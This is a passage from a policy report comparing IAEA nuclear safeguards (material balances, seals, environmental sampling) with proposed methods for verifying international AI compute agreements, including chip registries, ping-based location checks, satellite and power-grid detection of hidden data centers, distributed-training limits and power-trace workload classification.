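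That reasoning assumes other countries keep building newer chips. Under a worldwide halt, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, no newer chips would outclass the hidden ones, and only breakdowns would reduce the stock. Meanwhile, better training methods would make the remaining chips more useful. Suppose someone hides 3,200 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and 9 percent of them fail each year. After five years, about 2,000 would still work. If the computation needed for the same ability had fallen by a factor of three each year, 14 chips would be enough to train an equally capable model in 90 days.

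## Counting and tracing material and chips

Limits on supply don't affect the uranium or chips a country already has. To tell whether any is missing, inspectors need an account of how much there should be and a way to check it. The IAEA uses a calculation called the material balance for nuclear material. Nobody yet keeps a comparable account of the world's AI chips.

### The material balance

At least once a year, a plant that handles plutonium or uranium measures everything it holds and closes its books. The calculation is simple:

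material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 in spent fuel, ships 7,900 and measures 560 at the end. That leaves 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kilograms unaccounted for, or five significant quantities.

The missing 40 kilograms could easily be a measurement error. The operator estimates the plutonium in a tank of dissolved fuel from the volume of liquid and the concentration in a small sample. Neither figure is exact, and some plutonium sticks to the pipes or leaves with the waste. Eight tonnes a year is about what Japan's Rokkasho plant would separate at full capacity. A 1 percent error on that amount is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, which is also large enough to hide a theft.

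If 80 kilograms is the standard deviation, or typical size of the error, inspectors have to accept more false alarms to miss fewer thefts. If they set the alarm level to produce one false alarm in 20 annual balances, they would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Detecting the loss of a single significant quantity just as reliably would require measurements accurate to about 0.03 percent.

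Closing the books more often helps against a sudden theft. In one month, the plant handles about 670 kilograms, so a 1 percent error is less than 7 kilograms, and inspectors could reliably notice a loss of about 22 kilograms. But a thief could take a smaller amount each month. A badly calibrated instrument also tends to err in the same direction every time, so its errors add up over the year instead of canceling out.

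Large discrepancies can occur without theft. In 1994 the operator of a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, in Japan, acknowledged that about 70 kilograms of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up inside its equipment. Workers later recovered most of it by cleaning the equipment, but until then inspectors had to rely on rough measurements taken from outside.

### Seals and cameras

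Because the material balance is imprecise, inspectors also watch the ways out of the building. Someone who hid a theft within the measurement error would still have to get the plutonium out. Cameras cover the doors and the places where workers move containers, and radiation detectors cover openings in the shielding. Inspectors check the plant's design during construction partly to make sure they know about every door and pipe.

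Seals on a store of finished plutonium powder save inspectors from remeasuring every can. The IAEA's traditional metal seal closes over the ends of a wire, and technicians photograph the random scratches on its inside surface before use. If a thief cut the wire and fitted a new seal, its scratches wouldn't match the photograph.

Seals and cameras do not measure material, so if a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors lose what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge and have to measure the material again, with the same uncertainty as the first time. Seals and cameras are also of little use against an operator who falsifies the first measurement, so the agency takes its own samples and installs some of its own instruments.

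### A registry of chips

Chips are easier to count than dissolved plutonium because they are whole items with serial numbers. Nuclear inspectors can likewise count fuel assemblies at ordinary power stations. If a data center starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships out 5,000 and ends the year with 114,200, then 800 are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the difference.

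A registry would extend this account to the whole life of a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data center. Seven of the eight sets of proposals they compared include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. A full registry might work as follows:

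| Stage | What the registry records | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Wafers started and working processors produced | Rejected processors as well as good ones |
| Packaging and testing | An identity for each finished chip | That chips passed and rejected add up to the number received |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server | A sample of servers |
| Shipping and storage | Sender, recipient and route | Matching notices from both sides, and seals on the crates |
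| Data center | Owner, building and rack | A random sample of chips, and cameras or seals on the racks |
| Repair and disposal | Identity of each chip removed | The dead chip, before anyone destroys it |

Chip accounts are least certain when chips are made and when they are scrapped. A wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100, and some never work. If a factory made 10,000 such wafers and understated its share of working processors by one percentage point, it could hide 6,000 chips. That is nearly twice the 3,200 H100s needed for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A data center with 100,000 chips might replace thousands of faulty ones a year, and its owner could report working chips as scrap.

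In between, inspectors can rely on sampling. If 1 percent of the chips on a site's list are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 16 of 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 to have the same chance.

Inspectors would also have to check that each chip is the one on the list. Printed labels are easy to replace. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a smuggling network whose members, according to prosecutors, removed Nvidia's labels in American warehouses and replaced them with those of an invented company. One businessman and his Texas company had pleaded guilty in the case, which involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A better identifier is a secret key stored in the chip. The inspector chooses a random number, and the chip signs it with the key. *Mechanisms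 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips already in data centers and install cameras to confirm that none leave. This needs no new technology, but the owner has to let inspectors in.

### Which IAEA tools could work for AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She considered how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start.

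Krawec gives inventory lists a low rating. A nuclear plant's list records the type, amount, form and location of all its material, and the IAEA uses it in the material balance. In the AI version, data centers would confidentially submit a list of their chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec thinks the idea is sound but unlikely to be adopted soon, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

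That may be too pessimistic for a national registry. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested a first step that needs neither a treaty nor a new law (CNAS 2025). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or sells a controlled chip. This would cover only chips under American export controls, but those include most of the world's best chips.

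Voluntary reports get a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI developers could likewise publish more about the computation they use, their outside audits and known cases of misuse. They already publish some of this when they release models, but Krawec notes that the scheme depends on their willingness to continue.

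She gives her high rating to a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard each entry. Independent researchers could easily start one for AI because they wouldn't need permission or cooperation from any government or company, but a company or state with something to hide could stay out of it. These ratings are one researcher's judgment of what is feasible, and they give little indication of how much each tool would reveal.

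### What outsiders can count today

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that public information can identify the owners of most, but not all, of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

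The figures are given as numbers of chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, which is consistent with a world total of 20 million. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the same analysis. A registry could cover most of the world's capacity by starting with these five, though they are the firms least likely to hide a data center.

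Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) bases its estimates on company disclosures and outside analysts' work, not on a count of individual chips, so they have measurement errors much like those of a plutonium plant. The estimate for Google's own chips is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million, more than the total attributed to China. A 1 percent error in the world total would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 60 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^25 FLOP.

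Knowing who owns a chip also isn't enough to establish where it is or who uses it. Most leading AI developers rent at least some of the chips they train on, and Epoch AI tracks only ownership.

### Smuggling

Smugglers exploit the lack of a registry. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports compulsory location checks, cites an estimate that they took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, and another that they smuggled more than $1 billion worth in three months of 2025. The first figure is the middle of a CNAS range that runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If it is right and all the chips were H100s, they could complete a training run of more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, well above the threshold in California's law.

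C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. It traced purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, also went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

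Customs officers are unlikely to find smuggled chips by scanning containers, because the chips emit no radiation and travel inside servers that look much like the many traded legally. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts Reuters' discovery that American officials have hidden location trackers in selected server shipments they thought likely to be diverted. Trackers can reveal a route only if officials already suspect the shipment.

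A registry that began with finished chips would also miss theft earlier in the supply chain. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain about 2 million chips that TSMC had made for what appeared to be other customers. Preventing this would require checking who orders from the factory as well as how much it makes.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

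Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. Most proposals do this by measuring the delay in the chip's reply over the internet. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the landmark times the reply. Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate chips because the signals are weak inside a data center and people can fake them.

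Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. Since the message has to travel to the chip and back, each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur replies to a landmark in the same city within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometers of that landmark. If someone has moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, the reply will take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can appear farther from the landmark than it is but never closer. A slow reply proves little by itself, because the network may be busy.

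The method is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An unsigned briefing with the same title cites a 2022 experiment by Katharina Kohls and colleagues in which the median error was under 100 kilometers. That is usually accurate enough to identify the country, but half the errors were larger than the median, and a chip near a border could be on either side. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

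#### CSET's assessment

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the available methods in *Tracking AI Chips* in September 2026. It judged them on accuracy, security, ease of repetition and whether outsiders could verify the result. Timed pings and physical inspections did best, ahead of other remote location methods, inventory software, video inspections and schemes in which owners mail chips in for checking.

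CSET found that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had earlier put the cost of setting up a system below $1 million, but running one for millions of chips and following up suspicious results would cost more. A companion analysis, summarized in CSET's *Export Controls*, found pings more cost-effective than inspections and recommended combining pings with a small number of visits.

CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet and still use it to train a model, and the authorities learn only that the chip has stopped replying. Chips also stop replying when they are broken, in storage or in a data center that its owner keeps offline for security. If 1 percent of 5 million chips stopped replying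 for ordinary reasons like these, investigators would have 50,000 leads to sort through, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as extremely short of resources.

Chips on their way to a customer are usually switched off, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends adding video or on-site checks to cover shipping and storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting the secret key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could answer the pings from a computer in the permitted country while the chip ran elsewhere.

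Even an accurate location may not show whether anyone has broken the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to relying on location alone, but a weaker one to checking location at all, because an inspector who doesn't know where a chip is can't find out what it is doing.

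CSET mainly recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Otherwise, a ping could place a chip in Malaysia without anyone knowing whether it belonged there. CSET also proposes that an independent body run the landmarks and that companies be allowed to try different methods before the government chooses one.

#### The Chip Security Act

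The main American proposal to require location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require the most advanced AI chips to have security features before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill does not prescribe a technology, and owners of offline data centers could use periodic audits. Companies would keep the location data and tell the government only if they found a problem, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. An IAEA-style system would need more, because IAEA inspectors check an operator's records without waiting for the operator to report a problem.

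The bill was still a proposal on 26 May 2026, when Dorsey argued for it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). In September, CSET still treated a legal requirement as a decision for policymakers.

### Iran's unverified uranium

Inspectors can also lose track of physical material they have already measured. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms and estimated the rest from operating records. At 60 percent enrichment, the stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The unverified 8 kilograms amounted to about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the accounting was in good order at that point.

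A year later, the agency could no longer say even how much of the stock was left. For the material balance, it has an opening figure but no information on receipts or shipments and no closing measurement. By November 2026 the uranium had gone 17 months without its normal monthly check. Iran says talks on resuming inspections can't go ahead while the United States threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

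Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images from earlier that year showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium, but they couldn't show what the vehicles carried.

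If Iran lets inspectors back in, they can rebuild much of their account of its uranium by weighing what they find, measuring its enrichment and comparing both with the figures from June 2025. If some is missing, they may struggle to tell whether the bombing buried or scattered it or someone took it away. But they will be able to tell whether anyone has further enriched the uranium still in its containers.

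A gap in chip records would be harder to repair. Suppose inspectors lost access to a data center with 3,200 H100s for the same 17 months and then found every chip still in its rack. Their count would match the records, but the owner would have had time for five training runs of 10^25 FLOP and could have sent the resulting models anywhere.

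## Finding undeclared sites

Accounts, seals and location checks cover only the material and chips that inspectors know about. An undeclared site is a facility that a state was required to report but did not. In 1991 the IAEA learned that Iraq had many of them, some in buildings close to those its inspectors regularly visited. No treaty yet requires anyone to report AI data centers, so the nearest AI equivalent would be a data center that its owner fails to report under a future agreement.

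### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had declared a nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors checked the reactor fuel there about twice a year and found none missing. They had no right to enter the other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq was also installing calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with powerful magnets. The United States had used calutrons to make its first uranium bomb but soon replaced them with more efficient methods, and few Western analysts expected another country to try them.

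When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than 20. The ceasefire terms let them go anywhere in Iraq, and the United States gave them intelligence, including a defector's reports. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks driving away with calutron parts while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. By 1998 the IAEA had mapped and neutralized the program.

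These inspections also produced a new technique. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, bombing had damaged one site so badly that inspectors could not take their usual samples, and they wiped its equipment with cotton towels instead. The towels picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched, which revealed what Iraq had been doing there. The agency made such sampling part of its normal inspections in 1996. The Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997, extended the sampling to undeclared places.

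### Particles, satellite images and tips

Inspectors now carry sealed kits of six to ten cotton swipes, which technicians pack in a clean room to keep out dust. A laboratory at Seibersdorf, in Austria, removes the country's name from each sample before sending it to partner laboratories. It also sends them test samples to check their accuracy. The partners can examine single particles to learn how enriched the uranium is, how old it is and whether it has been in a reactor. They can also analyze a whole swipe, which is more sensitive but gives only an average. The IAEA can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. By 2021 it had collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*.

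Lützenkirchen (2010), in *How To Find the Needle in a Hay Stack*, explains that dust from an enrichment plant may contain uranium with an isotope mix characteristic of the process. The particles are hard to remove. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples. The inspectors still found enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted testing centrifuges there. But particles don't always show who enriched the uranium. Some of the highly enriched uranium found in Iran had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

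Inspectors can take swipe samples at a building only after something has led them to it. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and a few months later independent analysts published satellite images of its construction. American, British and French intelligence agencies exposed another plant, at Fordow, in 2009. Trade records can also help, because states with an Additional Protocol report their exports of sensitive equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm what it received. If the exporting state reports centrifuge parts and the importing state does not, the agency can ask about the missing parts.

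### Centrifuge plants

Better enrichment technology has made hidden plants harder to find. Before centrifuges, most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The first large American plant, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about half a mile long, whereas a small centrifuge plant fits in an ordinary industrial building. Diffusion also uses around 50 times as much electricity as modern centrifuges for the same amount of enrichment. To make one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium in a year, diffusion needs an average of about 1.5 megawatts and efficient centrifuges about 30 kilowatts, though early ones like Iran's use more.

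Centrifuges also leak very little, because the gas inside them is below atmospheric pressure. Networks of air samplers might detect particles downwind of an unknown plant, but a well-run centrifuge plant releases few. Reprocessing plants are easier to detect from a distance because cutting up spent fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas.

In November 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, a nuclear site that satellites had photographed for decades. Analysts could see the building but not the centrifuges inside.

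### What a data center shows and a model does not

A large data center is much easier to see than a centrifuge plant. Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation in satellite images. They then use permits and company documents to estimate how much power the site uses and how many chips it holds. Infrared images can help too, because a data center's temperature may stay nearly constant all day while its chips run and its cooling system removes the heat.

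Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' records as well as images, because a site takes many workers to build and needs technicians and a lot of specialized equipment besides chips. They would also check the design of declared data centers for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

Satellite images can correct official accounts. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compared images with company announcements for Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and the first Colossus site in Memphis. Activity on the ground did not match the announcements at either site. But images are unlikely to reveal whether a data center runs AI or something else. No single sign is always present, either. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a site in Indiana with the capacity of about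 818,000 H100s and none of the usual cooling equipment outside. Its size alone would draw attention, but a search that relied only on cooling equipment would overlook smaller sites like it.

A trained model gives off nothing that an outsider can detect. The dust on a server is the same whatever its chips have calculated, so swipe samples can't reveal a past training run. The evidence is in digital records and the model's weights, which the owner controls. Inspectors may find uranium particles in a hidden enrichment plant years after its owner has emptied it. In an emptied data center, they may be able to tell that it once held many servers, but not which models those servers trained.

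### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems:

- keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules;
- making sure all new chips go to monitored sites;
- finding existing chips at sites nobody has declared.

They asked whether each problem could still be solved as violations required fewer chips. At monitored sites, inspectors can watch every chip and, as a last resort, have the power cut. Authorities can track new chips from the few plants that make them. Both tasks become more expensive when smaller users must also be monitored, but the methods still work.

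Finding hidden sites is the first task to fail, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings of that size to rule out. If inspectors can't find hidden sites, the agreement covers only the chips that owners choose to declare. Yet existing proposals give detection less attention than monitoring. Six of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include satellite surveillance, while those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no method of finding hidden sites.

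Their estimates of what different sites show can be set beside the training each could do at 40 percent of peak speed:

| H100s at the site | Power for the servers | What an outsider might notice | Training possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for so small a building | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
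| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the equipment fits in a 12-meter container | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16 | 16 kW | Probably nothing | 5 × 10^22 FLOP |

A building for 10,000 H100s would cover only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above 10 megawatts are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

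The other methods reviewed have similar limits. Aircraft take more detailed pictures than satellites, but a state can refuse to let them fly over. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to a site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Intercepting network traffic reveals little about training done in a single building, because most of the data never leaves it.

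#### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

The evidence for this limit comes mainly from a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish how well the program detects small data centers. Even if it recognized half of them, it would miss all four in such a sample one time in 16.

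A nationwide search also has to avoid false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would leave analysts with 5,900 buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers is a broader test of what people can find with public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the catalog identifies sites holding 15 percent of the world's AI chips, while Epoch AI has traced the owners of 78 percent. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the 15 percent figure dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI was still expanding its search. Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites, so the other 85 percent of chips were not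 necessarily hard to find.

#### Comparing the limit with proposed thresholds

Satellites can detect sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, which is 625 times the 16 chips above which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. In less than three days, a site that size would reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold for their proposed ban. A 90-day training run at the European Union's threshold takes about 3,200 H100s, well below the satellite limit. A 90-day run at California's threshold takes about 32,000, enough for satellites to detect the site, but a developer could stay below the limit by using fewer chips and training for most of a year.

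Satellites could therefore help enforce an agreement that covered only the largest training runs, but enforcing the strictest proposal would also require other methods. The detection limit depends on a site's power use rather than its number of chips, so a site with more efficient chips could hold more computing power before reaching it. Some newer Nvidia servers use about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a 10-megawatt site could hold around 15,000 H100-equivalents.

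### Electricity records

Power companies may be able to find much smaller sites than satellites can. Koopmanschap and Barten think a steady load of 100 kilowatts would blend in with those of other businesses, but Parshall (2026) argues in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even a site with 16 H100s often stands out. Such a site draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes and close to what an efficient centrifuge plant needs to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year.

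The site's power use is also unusually steady, because a training run continues around the clock, while most businesses use much less electricity at night. Parshall estimates that about 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six typically had an average load above 90 percent of their peak. Inspectors could start with buildings whose loads are that steady.

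Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that at the peak there were some 4,000 illegal sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro, the provincial power company, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount recorded by customers' meters. Using about 9,000 devices, it narrowed down where the missing power was going and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80 percent. But this method detects stolen power, so it would miss a hidden data center that paid its bills.

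Electricity records may also miss a small site that shares a meter with a much larger user, and Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power. The method also requires trustworthy meters. A government can use it to look for illegal private data centers on its own territory, but the method is much weaker in a treaty between rivals, because each side would have to rely on records from the government it suspects.

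### Training across many sites

Developers no longer have to train a model in one place. With DiLoCo, a method Google researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on many batches of data before the sites combine their changes, instead of exchanging corrections after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that sites can process up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the data they send by the same factor.

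As of March 2026, the largest run of this kind over the public internet had produced a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model of similar size, on some standard tests and slightly worse on others. The training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each fragment of text. That is half the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run, and a twentieth of the European threshold. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so even the smallest sites were just over the proposed threshold of 16 H100s.

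Google has tested a newer version of DiLoCo on a smaller model, with 12 billion weights, using sites in four regions of the United States connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading models. They had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leaders, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up before 2030. It thinks the technical problems are solvable even for the largest models but does not expect the groups involved to gather enough chips. This obstacle applies mainly to small companies and volunteers pooling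 their computers, and a government that already had the chips would not face it.

Spreading a training run across sites also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a third. If the trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one in a single data center.

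When a training run is split across several sites, their size matters more to inspectors than their number. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would average more than 800 megawatts, so satellites could find all of them. Training spread across thousands of small sites would be much harder to find. Ansari warns that if such training keeps growing, the largest runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

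MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, has already changed its proposed agreement in response. The original version prohibited unmonitored training across many small sites, but inspectors who found one site could have had trouble proving that it was part of a larger run. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit, so any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to register. DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, so the limit restricts model size as well as the number of chips. In MIRI's simulations, a secret run at the scale of today's leading models costs nearly twice as much under the limit and needs five times as many sites.

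Random inspections could catch some of these runs, because finding one site might expose the rest. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP completed over two years would need about 130 sites with 16 H100s each. If those sites were hidden among about 235,000 plausible locations, inspectors making fewer than 3,000 visits a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

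A run of 10^25 FLOP would be harder to catch because it would need far fewer sites. Parshall's estimate rises to more than 20,000 inspections a year. All these figures depend on the assumption that an inspector who visits the right building always recognizes what is there.

### Missing chips and informants

A hidden data center needs chips, which all come from factories. If a registry tracks every new chip, inspectors have to search only for those made before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for after researchers had traced as many as they could. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. The count would have to be far more accurate to rule out a dangerous training run, and no realistic count would rule out a site with a few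 dozen chips.

Chip records are more useful when combined with other evidence. If a company can't say where 5,000 chips went, investigators can check its buildings and power bills and interview its former employees instead of searching a whole country. Satellite images and electricity records can also make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, a data center that looks like a warehouse may still use far more power than a warehouse would.

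People may reveal what sensors miss, as defectors did in Iraq. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would protect and reward people who report secret operations. MIRI expects a secret run at the scale of today's leading models to need tens of thousands of small sites, each with technicians to install and repair the equipment. It thinks it highly likely that someone would talk. This is a strong reason to expect the largest secret runs to be exposed, but a weaker one for smaller runs, which need fewer people.

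A tip also has to arrive in time for governments and inspectors to respond. They had that time with Natanz, which the exile group revealed more than three years before Iran enriched uranium to reactor grade there. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, however, could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

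## Checking what declared chips are used for

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so an inspector can hold a detector against a container and measure the enrichment of the uranium inside. A seal on the container then keeps the reading valid. Chips have no similar property to measure. An H100 that is training a forbidden model is physically identical to one running a chatbot for customers, and it can switch between the two in seconds. Inspectors who have confirmed that every chip is in its declared rack still have to find out what the chips are being used for.

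Nuclear weapons can also carry locks against misuse, called permissive action links, which sit inside a warhead and keep it from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting them in the 1960s, starting with weapons it kept in Europe, so that neither allied soldiers nor a rogue officer could use one without the president's approval. The owner installs these locks to control its own forces. They are not part of safeguards, and other countries learn nothing from them about the owner's plans. A treaty lock on AI chips would be more intrusive, because it would give foreign governments or an international agency a say in when the chips run.

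### What power use reveals

A chip's power use varies with its work. Training and inference both involve making predictions, but only training updates the weights. Memory speed limits these updates more than calculation speed does, so the chip briefly draws less power during each one, which gives training a recognizable pattern of power use.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current while the chip trained and ran 17 open-weight models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models it had not learned from. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three.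 It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Chips also report their own power use, temperature and memory use. Ansari cites an earlier test in which classifiers using such readings identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in that test were cooperative, and in April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested the method against evasion. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reported such a test, covering 20 families of disguise on nine chip models. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall but only 43 to 87 percent accurate in the hardest cases. Collecting the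 readings adds no overhead, and a cloud company could already use them to check on its customers. An inspector checking on the cloud company itself would need hardware that prevented the company from falsifying the readings.

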